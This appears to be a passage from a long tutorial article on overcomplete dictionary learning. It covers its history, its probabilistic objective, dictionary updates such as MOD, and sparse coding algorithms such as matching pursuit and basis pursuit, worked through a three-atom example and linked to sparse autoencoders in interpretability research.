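# K-SVD and Classical Overcomplete Dictionary Learning: Methods, Recovery Guarantees and What They Imply for Learned Features

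## What is an overcomplete dictionary, and why learn one?

Dictionary learning methods describe each data vector as a sum of a few building blocks, called atoms, each multiplied by a coefficient. They also learn the atoms from the data. A data vector is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness values of a small image patch, a short stretch of recorded speech, or the activations of one layer of a neural network (the numbers the layer computes for a given input). Each atom is a direction of unit length in the same d-dimensional space, and the m atoms make up the dictionary. The list of all m coefficients, most of them zero, is the vector's sparse code, and the atoms with nonzero coefficients are its support.

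A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than the data have dimensions (m > d). Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, instead compare the number of atoms with the effective dimensionality of the input, which is smaller than d when the data fill only part of the space.

Neuroscientists and signal-processing engineers developed most of dictionary learning in the 1990s and 2000s. Its best-known algorithm, K-SVD, extends K-means clustering by representing each vector as a sum of several atoms rather than by a single cluster centre. In the 2020s, interpretability researchers applied the same model to neural network activations.

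### The model and its objective

Put the n data vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Y, which is d by n. Put the atoms side by side as the columns of D, which is d by m, and the codes as the columns of X, which is m by n. The model is then

Y ≈ DX,

and the usual objective is to

minimise ‖Y − DX‖² over both D and X, subject to ‖xᵢ‖₀ ≤ k for every code xᵢ and ‖dⱼ‖ = 1 for every atom dⱼ.

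The first expression is the squared error summed over every entry of Y. The symbol ‖xᵢ‖₀ stands for the number of nonzero entries in the code xᵢ, and the sparsity level k is the largest number allowed.

Without the limit k on how many atoms each vector can use, any d linearly independent atoms reproduce every vector exactly, so a reconstruction error of zero gives no evidence that one set of atoms is better than another. With a small k, the error is low only if the atoms lie along directions that can be combined a few at a time to build the data. The limit also makes the problem hard. In their survey *Dictionaries for Sparse Representation Modeling*, Rubinstein, Bruckstein and Elad (2010) call the objective "combinatorial and highly non-convex" and conclude that one can hope for a local minimum at best.

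### What an orthogonal basis cannot do

The standard way to fit directions to data is principal component analysis (PCA), which computes the covariance matrix of the data and keeps the orthogonal eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. PCA then represents every vector with these same directions, while a sparse model can use a different set of atoms for each vector. PCA therefore fits one subspace to the whole data set, and the sparse model fits a large collection of small subspaces, one for each choice of k atoms.

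A small case in the plane makes the difference concrete, and its three atoms will come up again in later sections:

- the horizontal atom d₁ = (1,0)
- the vertical atom d₂ = (0,1)
- the diagonal atom d₃ = (1,1)/√2

Suppose that every data point lies on one of the three lines through these atoms, with equally many points on each line and the same spread on both sides of the origin. The covariance matrix is then proportional to [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]], and its eigenvectors are (1,1)/√2 and (1,−1)/√2. PCA therefore finds the diagonal atom, but its other axis points in a direction where there are no data. The point (3,0) needs two coefficients on the PCA axes, both equal to 3/√2, but only one on the three-atom dictionary.

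No other pair of axes would match more than two of the three lines. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) note that this limit also holds for independent component analysis, a relative of PCA that allows non-orthogonal directions but no more of them than input dimensions. An algorithm without the limit can find all the lines. Lewicki and Sejnowski (1997), in *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding*, generated two-dimensional data from three known directions in one run and four in another, and started their learning algorithm from random vectors. After 30 iterations the learned directions matched the true ones in every case, though the algorithm estimated their lengths less precisely. The data were clean, synthetic and two-dimensional, so the result shows that recovery is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens.

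With extra atoms, a dictionary can have one for each kind of structure that recurs in the data, even when there are more kinds than dimensions. Engineers had long used fixed overcomplete sets of waves and wavelets, but learning the atoms brings a separate gain. For speech, Lewicki and Sejnowski compared two dictionaries of 128 atoms each on segments of 64 samples. The fixed Fourier dictionary needed 3.86 bits per sample and the learned one 2.19. The recordings came from a single speaker reading ten sentences, which favours a dictionary fitted to that speaker.

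Overcomplete dictionaries also have drawbacks. In an orthogonal basis, each vector has exactly one code, and each coefficient is the inner product of the vector with a basis direction. In an overcomplete dictionary, the same vector has infinitely many codes, and the sparse one is not a linear function of the data. With the three atoms, for example, the sparsest code of (1,0) is 1 on the horizontal atom, and the sparsest code of (0,1) is 1 on the vertical atom. The two vectors sum to (1,1), but the sparsest code of (1,1) is √2 on the diagonal atom alone. This is not the sum of the first two codes, so no single matrix can produce all three. Rubinstein and colleagues point out a practical drawback of learned dictionaries. Unlike the Fourier transform, they have no inner structure that would allow a fast implementation.

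### One vector with three codes

Now take the vector (3,1), which lies on none of the three lines. One atom cannot reproduce it, but any two can:

| Coefficient on d₁ | Coefficient on d₂ | Coefficient on d₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | (3,0) + (0,1) = (3,1) |
| 2 | 0 | √2 | (2,0) + (1,1) = (3,1) |
| 0 | −2 | 3√2 | (0,−2) + (3,3) = (3,1) |

All three codes have two nonzero entries and zero error. They belong to the family (3 − t, 1 − t, √2·t), where t can be any number. The values t = 0, t = 1 and t = 3 give the three rows of the table, and every other value gives a code that uses all three atoms. The family exists because the atoms are linearly dependent. Since d₁ + d₂ = √2·d₃, replacing one unit each of the horizontal and vertical atoms with √2 units of the diagonal atom leaves the sum unchanged.

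With k = 2, every row of the table reconstructs the input perfectly, so all the rows score equally under the objective. This matters if someone wants to interpret the code as well as compress the data. Suppose the diagonal atom stands for some property of the input. The property is then present in two of the three codes, with strengths of 1.41 and 4.24, and absent from the third. Whether a sparse code is unique depends on the dictionary and on how small k is. With three atoms in a plane, k = 2 is too large for the code to be unique.

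### Coding, learning and prediction

The phrase "sparse coding" often refers to three different problems, and a method can do well on one and badly on another. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) compares the three problems.

Sparse coding in the strict sense starts from a known dictionary D. Given a vector y, the task is to find the code x with at most k nonzero entries that minimises ‖y − Dx‖². For y = (3,1) and k = 1, the best code puts 3 on the horizontal atom, which leaves a squared error of 1 (the diagonal atom would leave 2). One can check three atoms by hand, but with 100 atoms and k = 5, each vector has about 75 million possible supports, so in practice people use pursuit algorithms, which look for a good support without trying them all.

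In dictionary learning, Y is known but D and X are not. Most algorithms, including K-SVD, alternate between coding every vector with the dictionary fixed and using those codes to improve the dictionary. A single vector is little help in finding the dictionary. For example, the point (3,1) gives no evidence for or against a diagonal atom, and it takes many points close to the diagonal line to reveal one.

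The remaining problem is to train an encoder, a function that outputs a code in one pass, which avoids solving an optimisation problem for each new vector. This approach is called amortised because training takes a lot of computation once, and each code afterwards takes very little. However, as *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out, the encoder may not output the code that an exact search would find.

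The three-atom dictionary shows how this can go wrong. A natural first attempt at an encoder takes the inner product of the vector with every atom and keeps the two largest. For (3,1) the inner products are 3, 1 and 2.83, so the encoder keeps 3 on the horizontal atom and 2.83 on the diagonal one. This reconstructs the vector as (5,2), a squared error of 5. The support is good, since the code (2, 0, √2) uses the same two atoms with no error, but the coefficients are too large because the atoms overlap and each inner product counts some of the same part of the vector. In an orthogonal basis the atoms don't overlap, so the inner products give the exact coefficients. Training the encoder's weights can reduce the average error but doesn't guarantee the right code for any particular vector.

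A low reconstruction error therefore does not show that the codes are correct. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that if the codes are wrong, the account of which features are active is also wrong, even if the reconstruction is accurate. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every continuous sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but selects different atoms on a nonzero fraction of the inputs. The first two rows of the table above are a small example of the same problem.

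### Order, sign and scale

Even with perfect data and unlimited computing time, no method that uses only Y can determine the order, sign or length of the atoms. The product DX stays the same if we reorder the atoms and the rows of X together, flip the signs of an atom and its coefficients, or double an atom's length and halve its coefficients.

The unit-length rule fixes the scale of the atoms by convention. It is also needed in versions of the objective that penalise the size of coefficients instead of counting them, because longer atoms and smaller coefficients would otherwise lower the penalty without improving the fit. The rule doesn't fix the atoms' order or sign, so a three-atom dictionary has 6 possible orders and 8 choices of sign, giving 48 equivalent answers. "Unique" in this field therefore means unique up to order, sign and scale, and anyone comparing two learned dictionaries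 has to match up their atoms first.

These ambiguities are harmless because all 48 versions contain the same three lines. The ambiguity among the three codes of (3,1) is more serious because each code uses a different set of lines.

### Why the subject returned

The revival began with attempts to explain why many single neurons in neural networks respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions by using almost orthogonal directions, and that this works because few features are active at once. Others had already suggested the idea when *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks trained on synthetic data. In one experiment, a network had two dimensions in which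 to represent five features. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. If real networks do the same, their activations follow Y ≈ DX with an overcomplete D, and finding the features becomes what the paper calls "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem", although it expected the scale to make this a major engineering challenge. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of what they found in toy models would carry over to real networks.

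The tool that researchers took to this problem was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns a dictionary and an encoder together. Classical methods run a search for every vector, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, considers unworkable at the scale of modern language models. An SAE replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and a simple cut-off. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the two common forms. With y for the activation vector and x for its code, the version with a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, is

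x = ReLU(W(y − b) + c), ŷ = Dx + b.

The matrix W and the offsets b and c belong to the encoder. The linear decoder multiplies the code by D, whose columns are the atoms, and adds b back. Training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖x‖₁, where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. The TopK version drops the penalty and the offset c, keeps the k largest entries of W(y − b) and sets the others to zero, so one again chooses k directly. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million atoms on activations from GPT-4. They initialised each encoder as the transpose of its decoder, so before training it was the inner-product encoder that turned (3,1) into (5,2). The classical model allows coefficients of either sign, but in both of these forms the active coefficients are positive (with TopK, almost always). The code with −2 on the vertical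 atom is then unavailable unless the dictionary also contains (0,−1). Nelson and colleagues report that trained SAEs often contain such pairs of opposite atoms.

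## Where did dictionary learning come from?

For decades, engineers took dictionaries from mathematics rather than data. The Fourier basis was the standard choice from the 1960s, especially after Cooley and Tukey published a fast algorithm for it in 1965. It describes a signal as a sum of waves that each span its whole length. Rubinstein and colleagues trace many later designs to the weaknesses of this basis. A smooth signal needs only a few low-frequency waves, but a sudden jump produces large coefficients at all frequencies, so an approximation that keeps only the low ones blurs the jump.

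### From designed to learned dictionaries

Shorter atoms help because a jump then affects only nearby atoms. Wavelets, which mathematicians developed in the 1980s, are shifted and stretched copies of one short oscillation. They give optimal approximations of one-dimensional signals that are smooth apart from a finite number of jumps, without anyone having to locate the jumps first. Images are harder, because their edges are long curves and standard two-dimensional wavelets suit isolated points. Wavelet coefficients are also very sensitive to small shifts of the signal. Simoncelli and colleagues concluded in 1992 that fixing this required more atoms than an orthogonal basis can hold.

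In 1993 Mallat and Zhang proposed matching pursuit, which picks a few atoms from any overcomplete collection. Chen, Donoho and Saunders followed with basis pursuit, and suggested merging several bases into one dictionary. For example, a signal of 64 samples might be the sum of one complex Fourier wave and one spike (a single nonzero sample). Representing it takes 64 coefficients in the Fourier basis, because a spike contains every frequency equally, and 64 in a basis of spikes, because the wave is nonzero at every sample. With the merged dictionary of 128 atoms, it takes only two coefficients.

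These methods separated choosing the atoms from finding a code, and engineers could put any atoms they liked into the dictionary. But a designed dictionary works only as well as the mathematical model behind it, and Rubinstein and colleagues judge such models too simple for most natural signals. The alternative was to learn the atoms from data, as PCA already did, although PCA could learn only an orthogonal basis.

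### Olshausen and Field's experiment

Olshausen and Field drew attention to learned dictionaries in 1996 with *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, which set out to explain the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex (V1). A cell's receptive field is the part of the visual field to which it responds, together with the pattern of light and dark that excites or inhibits it there. In simple cells these patterns are localised (confined to a small area), oriented like a short bar or edge, and bandpass (matched to detail of a particular size).

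Several groups had trained algorithms on natural images to obtain such patterns, but none had produced a full set with all three properties. PCA gives patterns that cover the whole patch. It uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, which contain very little information about edges. Olshausen and Field point out that the components look the same after scrambling the images' phases, which destroys the edges but keeps the strength of each frequency.

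Their own data came from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. Before training, they filtered the photographs to even out the frequencies and remove the very highest, which contain artefacts of the pixel grid. Without filtering, the squared error would mainly measure coarse shading, because natural images vary most at low frequencies. They then cut out patches of 16 by 16 pixels and trained a dictionary of 192 atoms. That is fewer than the 256 pixels in a patch, so the dictionary was not overcomplete in the sense m > d, although the algorithm allows overcomplete dictionaries.

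In the notation used here, the objective for one patch y is to minimise

‖y − Dx‖² + λ Σⱼ S(xⱼ/σ),

where σ sets the scale of the coefficients, λ sets the weight of the second term, and S is a function that makes it cheaper to concentrate activity in a few coefficients than to spread it over many. They tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) for S, with similar results. None of these counts the nonzero coefficients, so the method has no fixed sparsity level k.

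Training alternated between codes and atoms:

1. Start with random atoms.
2. For each patch, hold D fixed and adjust the code x until the objective changes by less than 1%.
3. After 100 patches, hold the codes fixed and move the atoms a small step in the direction that lowers the average error.
4. Adjust the length of each atom so that all coefficients keep the same variance, and return to step 2.

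The atoms settled after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches. All but a few low-frequency atoms were small oriented patterns, and together the atoms covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. Training made the codes sparser. The kurtosis of the coefficients, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large, rose from 7 with random atoms to 20 with learned ones. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance.

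Nobody knows the true atoms of a natural photograph, if there are any, so these results can't show that the algorithm found the correct dictionary. Olshausen and Field therefore also ran it on artificial images built from known parts: single pixels, gratings, and overlapping Gabor functions (waves that fade with distance from a centre). It recovered the parts in all three cases.

### What the experiment showed about the brain

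The result showed that keeping the information in the image and using a sparse code are together enough to produce patterns with the main spatial properties of simple cells. This does not show that the cortex learns its receptive fields this way. Olshausen and Field expected several other algorithms based on similar principles to give comparable patterns. They also wrote that the outcome should not be surprising, because natural images contain localised, oriented structure. A good match could therefore reflect the images more than the learning method.

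The learned atoms also matched simple cells only approximately. They had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with roughly 1.5 octaves and a ratio of 2 in simple cells. The model did not account for cells that respond to one direction of motion, or for the strongly nonlinear cells later in the visual pathway. Olshausen and Field noted that a network with local connections could implement their equations, but they did not test whether the cortex contains such a network.

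In their 1997 paper, Olshausen and Field took up the overcomplete case. They observed that a sparse code then uses only the atoms needed for a given image, so the units' responses, like the sparsest codes on the three-atom dictionary, are not purely linear. They suggested this as a possible explanation for the weak nonlinearities seen in simple cells and made predictions for experimenters to test.

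### Deriving the objective from probabilities

The objective looks like a compromise between two separate wishes, but it also follows from a statistical model of how the data arise. Harpur and Prager had noticed the connection, and Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, worked it out. Suppose that each data vector is a combination of atoms plus noise,

y = Dx + e,

where every entry of e is an independent Gaussian number with variance s². The probability density of y for a given code is then

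p(y | x, D) ∝ exp(−‖y − Dx‖² / 2s²).

Suppose also that the coefficients are independent, and that each is usually close to zero and occasionally large. This assumption is the prior, and one can write it as

p(x) ∝ exp(−β Σⱼ S(xⱼ)),

where β sets how strongly the density favours small values of S. The joint density of the data and the code is the product of the two expressions. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and multiplying by 2s² gives

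‖y − Dx‖² + λ Σⱼ S(xⱼ), with λ = 2s²β,

apart from a constant. The most probable code is thus the one that minimises squared error plus a sparsity penalty. The weight λ also acquires a meaning, since it should be larger when the data are noisier.

The choice of prior determines the penalty. A Laplace density, proportional to exp(−β|x|), gives the absolute value, which is also the penalty in the ReLU form of the sparse autoencoder. A Cauchy density, proportional to 1/(1 + x²), gives log(1 + x²), the penalty in Olshausen and Field's main experiment. The three-atom dictionary shows how the priors differ. Take the vector (10,10), which lies on the diagonal line, and require exact reconstruction:

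| Prior | Penalty on each coefficient | Best code for (10,10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | x² | (5, 5, 7.07) |
| Laplace | absolute value of x | (0, 0, 14.14) |
| Cauchy | log(1 + x²) | (0.05, 0.05, 14.07) |

The Gaussian prior spreads the vector over all three atoms. As Lewicki and Sejnowski note, its code is a linear function of the data, so it can be computed with a single matrix. The Laplace prior sets the two unneeded coefficients exactly to zero. The Cauchy prior leaves them very small but not zero, because its penalty, log(1 + x²), is flat at x = 0 and shrinking them further barely reduces it. A "sparse" code in the early papers can therefore be one with many values near zero, and counting its active atoms requires a cut-off.

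### Why atoms need a fixed length

So far the derivation says how to choose a code when D is known. To choose D by maximum likelihood, one wants the dictionary that makes the observed data most probable whatever the codes were, so one has to add up over all of them:

p(y | D) = ∫ p(y | x, D) p(x) dx.

This integral runs over hundreds of coefficients, so nobody can compute it directly. Olshausen showed that the 1996 algorithm in effect replaces it with the integrand's highest value, which occurs at the most probable code. This is reasonable if the noise is small and the integrand has one clear peak.

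This shortcut is the reason for the unit-length rule. If the diagonal atom had length 100 instead of 1, its coefficient for (10,10) would fall from 14.14 to 0.14, and the Laplace penalty would fall with it. The full integral does not favor long atoms in this way, because very long atoms spread the model's probability over a huge region and leave little near the data.

Olshausen found the missing term by keeping track of the uncertainty in each coefficient. If coefficient j has variance vⱼ around its best value, this adds the sum of vⱼ‖dⱼ‖² to the objective, which grows with the length of the atoms. The 1996 algorithm lacks this term, so it needs a separate rule for the lengths, which Olshausen called "rather ad hoc by comparison". In his preliminary trials, including the uncertainty did not change the solutions much, although he still kept the atoms normalised. Most later methods rescale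 every atom to length 1 after each update.

### Updating the atoms by small steps or all at once

When the codes are fixed, only the squared error ‖Y − DX‖² depends on D. Its derivative is −2(Y − DX)Xᵀ, so a gradient step is

D ← D + η(Y − DX)Xᵀ,

where η is a small positive step size. For a single data vector, this adds η times xⱼ times the residual y − Dx to atom j. Each active atom moves towards the part of the data that the code has failed to explain (or away from it, if its coefficient is negative), and atoms with larger coefficients move further.

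For example, suppose the point (3,1) is coded as 3 times the horizontal atom (1,0), which leaves a residual of (0,1). With a step size of η = 0.1, the atom becomes (1,0) + 0.1 × 3 × (0,1) = (1, 0.3), or (0.96, 0.29) after rescaling. It has turned most of the way towards the data point, whose direction is (0.95, 0.32). If the coefficient stays at 3 and the atom isn't rescaled, the next step gives (1, 0.33), and later steps approach (1, 1/3), where the residual is zero.

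There is no need to approach that answer gradually. Setting the derivative to zero gives (Y − DX)Xᵀ = 0, and solving for D gives

D = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

In the example this gives (3,1) × 3 / 9 = (1, 1/3) in one step. Engan and colleagues introduced this update in 1999 as the method of optimal directions (MOD). *Multi-frame compression* (Engan, 2000) presents it as a way to design dictionaries for compressing signals block by block. MOD alternates the update with a coding step. For that step, Engan used variants of matching pursuit or FOCUSS, which finds a sparse code by solving a series of weighted least-squares problems. The new atoms again need rescaling. If XXᵀ has no inverse, for instance because no vector uses one of the atoms, a pseudo-inverse can take its place.

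For fixed codes X, MOD chooses the dictionary with the lowest squared error. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) show in *K-SVD* that infinitely many sufficiently small gradient steps with X fixed would reach the same dictionary. Olshausen and Field's method takes one such step before recomputing the codes, so MOD makes much more progress per round. Rubinstein and colleagues report that MOD typically converges in only a few rounds.

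MOD's update requires inverting XXᵀ, an m × m matrix, where m is the number of atoms. Standard methods take on the order of m³ operations, so doubling the number of atoms requires about eight times as many. This hardly matters for a few hundred atoms, but for the autoencoder with 16 million atoms that Gao and colleagues trained, the inverse would have about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ entries and take up roughly a petabyte at four bytes each. Gradient steps don't require the inverse, so they are practical for dictionaries that are too large for MOD.

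### Better approximations and other priors

Lewicki and Sejnowski found that Olshausen and Field's shortcut tended to fail when the noise was low or the dictionary had many more atoms than dimensions. They instead approximated the integral by fitting a Gaussian around the most probable code, which accounts for the width of the peak as well as its height. This adds a term, −½ log det H, to the logarithm of the integral, where H measures how sharply the density falls away from the peak. With this term, the atoms do not need a separate rule for their length, and one can compare dictionaries or priors by how probable they make the same data. Aharon and colleagues caution that a Gaussian may be too simple to describe the real shape of the density.

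The same framework explains the relation to independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed sources. If there are as many atoms as dimensions, the atoms are linearly independent, and there is no noise, then each vector has only one code, D⁻¹y, and the integral reduces to p(D⁻¹y) · |det D⁻¹|. Olshausen showed that maximising this gives the ICA learning rule that Bell and Sejnowski (1995) had derived from a different starting point. The determinant also keeps the atoms from growing. ICA requires as many atoms as dimensions because D⁻¹ exists only when D is square. *Learning Overcomplete Representations* (Lewicki and Sejnowski, 2000) presents its method as a generalisation of ICA that removes this limit, so that one can try to separate more sources than there are recorded mixtures.

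Kreutz-Delgado and colleagues (2003) added a prior on the dictionary and looked for the most probable dictionary given the data. According to Aharon and colleagues, one version fixed only the sum of all the squared entries of D. Individual atoms could then differ in length, and the short ones fell out of use because an atom of length 0.5 needs a coefficient twice as large as a unit atom does, which incurs a higher penalty. Another version therefore fixed the length of every atom. Kreutz-Delgado and colleagues computed the codes with FOCUSS and updated D with gradient steps, which avoided the matrix inverse used in MOD but made training slower.

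Others put structure into the dictionary to make it easier to learn. In 2005 Lesage and colleagues trained a union of orthonormal bases, a learned counterpart of the merged dictionaries of the 1990s. Coding is simple because finding the best code within one orthonormal basis takes only inner products and a shrinking step. But this structure restricts which atoms can occur together in the dictionary, and the method performed worse in experiments than methods with unconstrained atoms.

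### What the K-SVD authors wanted to improve

By 2006 there were several working algorithms, and Aharon and colleagues judged them by four criteria. They were introducing K-SVD as a competitor, so their list was also an argument for it, but most of the points follow from the update rules.

The first was flexibility, meaning that a user should be able to choose any pursuit algorithm for the coding step, depending on the time available or how the dictionary would later be used. MOD and the methods with a prior on D already allowed this. Simplicity meant staying close to K-means, which alternates between assigning each vector to a cluster centre and moving the centres, and is easy to explain and program. They also credited MOD with substantial progress towards simplicity.

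The K-SVD paper's most serious complaint about earlier methods was that they were all quite slow. Gradient updates take many small steps, and the matrix inverse makes MOD nearly impractical for very large dictionaries. The paper also called for a single, well-defined objective, a need it said some earlier work had overlooked. If one step of an algorithm lowers the error and another increases sparsity, but no common quantity improves in both, the algorithm can oscillate without making progress.

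Their remaining objection was that nearly all the methods held the codes fixed while changing the dictionary, even though a changed atom usually needs different coefficients. In the example with (3,1), the rescaled MOD atom points exactly at the data and needs a coefficient of 3.16, but the coefficient stays at 3 until the next coding step. When many atoms overlap, each update has to compensate for such outdated coefficients. Aharon and colleagues thought this severely limited training speed, and designed K-SVD to change an atom and its coefficients together.

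## How is a sparse code found when the dictionary is known?

Most dictionary learning methods recompute the sparse code of every data vector each time the dictionary changes, so they need a fast way to find these codes. They can either limit the code to k nonzero coefficients and minimise the error ‖y − Dx‖², or set a limit on the error and find the code with the fewest nonzero coefficients that stays within it.

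### Why exact sparse coding is hard

Natarajan (1995), in *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*, studied the problem of finding the sparsest code whose error stays within a given limit, which is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every case in polynomial time would therefore give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, including many for which decades of attempts have found none.

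Sparse coding is hard because an algorithm for it could also solve an NP-hard covering puzzle. Given d items and a list of groups of three items each, the puzzle is to choose groups that together contain every item exactly once. Each group becomes an atom with the entry 1/√3 for each of its three items and 0 for the rest, and y is the vector of d ones. Since d/3 atoms have only d nonzero entries in total, they can reproduce y only if no two of them overlap. An algorithm that always found an exact code with d/3 atoms when one existed would therefore solve the puzzle.

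The problem remains hard when codes must be non-negative, because all the coefficients in this construction are positive (each is √3). *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems* (Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues, 2019) extends the hardness result to this case. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't make the problem easy in general either. If an exact code exists, the lowest possible error is zero, so an algorithm that always came within a factor of 100 of the lowest error would have to find an exact code.

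NP-hardness describes the worst case over all dictionaries and vectors, so particular cases can still be easy. With an orthogonal basis, for example, one only has to keep the k largest inner products. Small problems can also be solved exactly. In *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations*, Jokar and Pfetsch computed the sparsest codes for small instances with branch-and-cut, a search that can discard many supports without trying each one, and used the results to judge faster methods.

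If k is fixed, trying every support takes polynomial time, but still far too long to be practical. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) puts the work at about dk² operations per support. For 100 atoms in 50 dimensions and k = 5, that is roughly 9 × 10¹⁰ operations for one vector. Pursuit algorithms need far fewer, and theorems guarantee that they find the right code when it is sparse enough.

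### Matching pursuit

Mallat and Zhang's matching pursuit (1993) builds the code one atom at a time. It is a greedy algorithm, meaning that it makes the best choice available at each step without looking ahead:

1. Set every coefficient to zero and the residual r to y.
2. Compute the inner product of r with every atom and choose the atom for which it is largest in absolute value.
3. Add this inner product to the atom's coefficient, and subtract the atom times the inner product from r.
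4. Stop after a set number of steps or when r is short enough. Otherwise return to step 2.

Each pass takes about md multiplications, nearly all of them in step 2. If the chosen inner product is c, the squared error falls by c², the largest reduction any single atom can give.

On the three-atom dictionary, the vector (3,1) has inner products of 3, 1 and 2.83 with the horizontal, vertical and diagonal atoms. Matching pursuit first gives the horizontal atom a coefficient of 3, which reduces the squared error from 10 to 1. The residual (0,1) is the vertical atom, so the second pass gives the exact code (3, 1, 0).

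It finishes so quickly only because these two atoms are at right angles. Without the vertical atom, the second pass would choose the diagonal one with a coefficient of 0.71, leaving a residual of (−0.5, 0.5). The horizontal coefficient of 3 would then be too large, so the third pass would lower it to 2.5, leaving a residual of (0, 0.5). Every further pair of passes would halve the residual. The coefficients would approach their exact values, 2 and √2, but never reach them.

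### Orthogonal matching pursuit

In the same year, Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad published a version that avoids this endless correction by recomputing all the coefficients after each choice:

1. Start with an empty support S and the residual r = y.
2. Compute the inner product of r with every atom and add the atom with the largest absolute value to S.
3. Find the coefficients on S that minimise the squared error. If D_S contains only the atoms in S, they are (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀy.
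4. Set r to y minus the new reconstruction, and stop if S has k atoms or r is short enough. Otherwise return to step 2.

After step 3, the residual is at right angles to every atom in S, so the algorithm never chooses an atom twice. With only the horizontal and diagonal atoms, it finds the code (2, √2) in two passes. With all three atoms, it chooses the horizontal atom and then the vertical one, and returns (3, 1, 0), as matching pursuit did.

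Bruckstein and colleagues say the method takes about kmd operations in total. For 100 atoms in 50 dimensions and k = 5, that is 25,000, nearly four million times fewer than exhaustive search takes. They also note that statisticians have used the method since at least the 1960s, calling it forward stepwise regression.

A greedy choice can still be wrong. *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (Chen, Donoho and Saunders, 2001) describes an extreme case that Chen constructed in 1993. The signal is an equal mixture of ten atoms, each a single spike, from a dictionary of 1,024. Every other atom combines a spike elsewhere with a small copy of the whole signal. If the signal has norm 1, its inner product is 0.45 with each of these incorrect atoms but only 0.32 with each of the ten correct ones. The algorithm selects all 1,014 incorrect atoms before any correct one, so needing little computation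 per step does not help it find the sparse code. The dictionary is artificial, and because its atoms are linearly independent, solving an ordinary system of linear equations would give the right code.

### Basis pursuit

Chen and colleagues proposed to choose all the coefficients together. Basis pursuit replaces the number of nonzero coefficients with the sum of their absolute values, the ℓ1 norm:

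minimise ‖x‖₁ subject to Dx = y.

This problem is convex, so it has no local minima in which an algorithm could get stuck. It is also equivalent to a linear program, a type of problem for which good solvers already existed:

1. Write each coefficient as a difference xⱼ = uⱼ − vⱼ, where uⱼ and vⱼ are at least zero.
2. Minimise the sum of all the uⱼ and vⱼ, subject to Du − Dv = y.
3. Solve this with the simplex method or an interior-point method, and subtract v from u to get the code.

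The program has 2m unknowns and d equations. The simplex method starts with d linearly independent atoms that reproduce y, then swaps one atom for another as long as this lowers the ℓ1 norm. Interior-point methods typically take a few dozen iterations, each of which solves a linear system. For a general dictionary, solving it directly takes on the order of d³ operations. Chen and colleagues therefore used only dictionaries with fast transforms, such as wavelet packets, and solved the systems approximately. Their largest problem had 8,192 equations and 212,992 unknowns.

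For (3,1), every exact code has the form (3 − t, 1 − t, √2·t), and the three codes with two atoms have the following costs:

| Atoms used | Code | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical | (3, 1, 0) | 4 |
| Horizontal and diagonal | (2, 0, √2) | 3.41 |
| Vertical and diagonal | (0, −2, 3√2) | 6.24 |

The ℓ1 norm is 4 − 0.59t between t = 0 and t = 1, and 2 + 1.41t between t = 1 and t = 3. It is smallest at t = 1, so basis pursuit returns the horizontal and diagonal atoms.

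Orthogonal matching pursuit returned the horizontal and vertical atoms for the same vector and dictionary. Both algorithms worked as intended, and the two codes are equally good under the original objective. The pursuit algorithm, as well as the dictionary, can therefore affect whether a code includes the diagonal atom and any property that atom stands for.

Adding up |xⱼ|ᵖ with p below 1, as FOCUSS does, is closer to counting nonzeros, but it makes the problem non-convex. For (3,1), all three codes in the table are then local minima, and which one an algorithm finds can depend on where it starts.

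### Why the ℓ1 norm gives zeros

An example with two coefficients shows why the ℓ1 norm favours sparse codes. Suppose the exact codes are the points on the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 4. Points with the same ℓ1 norm form a diamond whose corners lie on the axes. As the diamond grows from the origin, it first touches the line at a corner, (0, 2), where one coefficient is zero. Points with the same sum of squares form a circle, which has no corners and first touches the line at (0.8, 1.6), where both coefficients are active. The diamond would first touch the line along a whole side only if that side were parallel to the line.

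With three coefficients, the diamond becomes an octahedron. For (3,1), it first touches the line of exact codes on an edge, where the vertical atom's coefficient is zero. Minimising the sum of squares happens to give the same code for this vector. For (3,2), however, it gives (1.75, 0.75, 1.77), with all three atoms active, while minimising the ℓ1 norm gives (1, 0, 2.83).

These corners and edges alone guarantee only modest sparsity. A linear program with d equations has an optimal solution with at most d nonzero values, and usually exactly d. For a typical vector in 50 dimensions, basis pursuit therefore uses 50 atoms. It gives a much sparser code only if the vector is a combination of a few atoms.

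### The lasso and shrinkage

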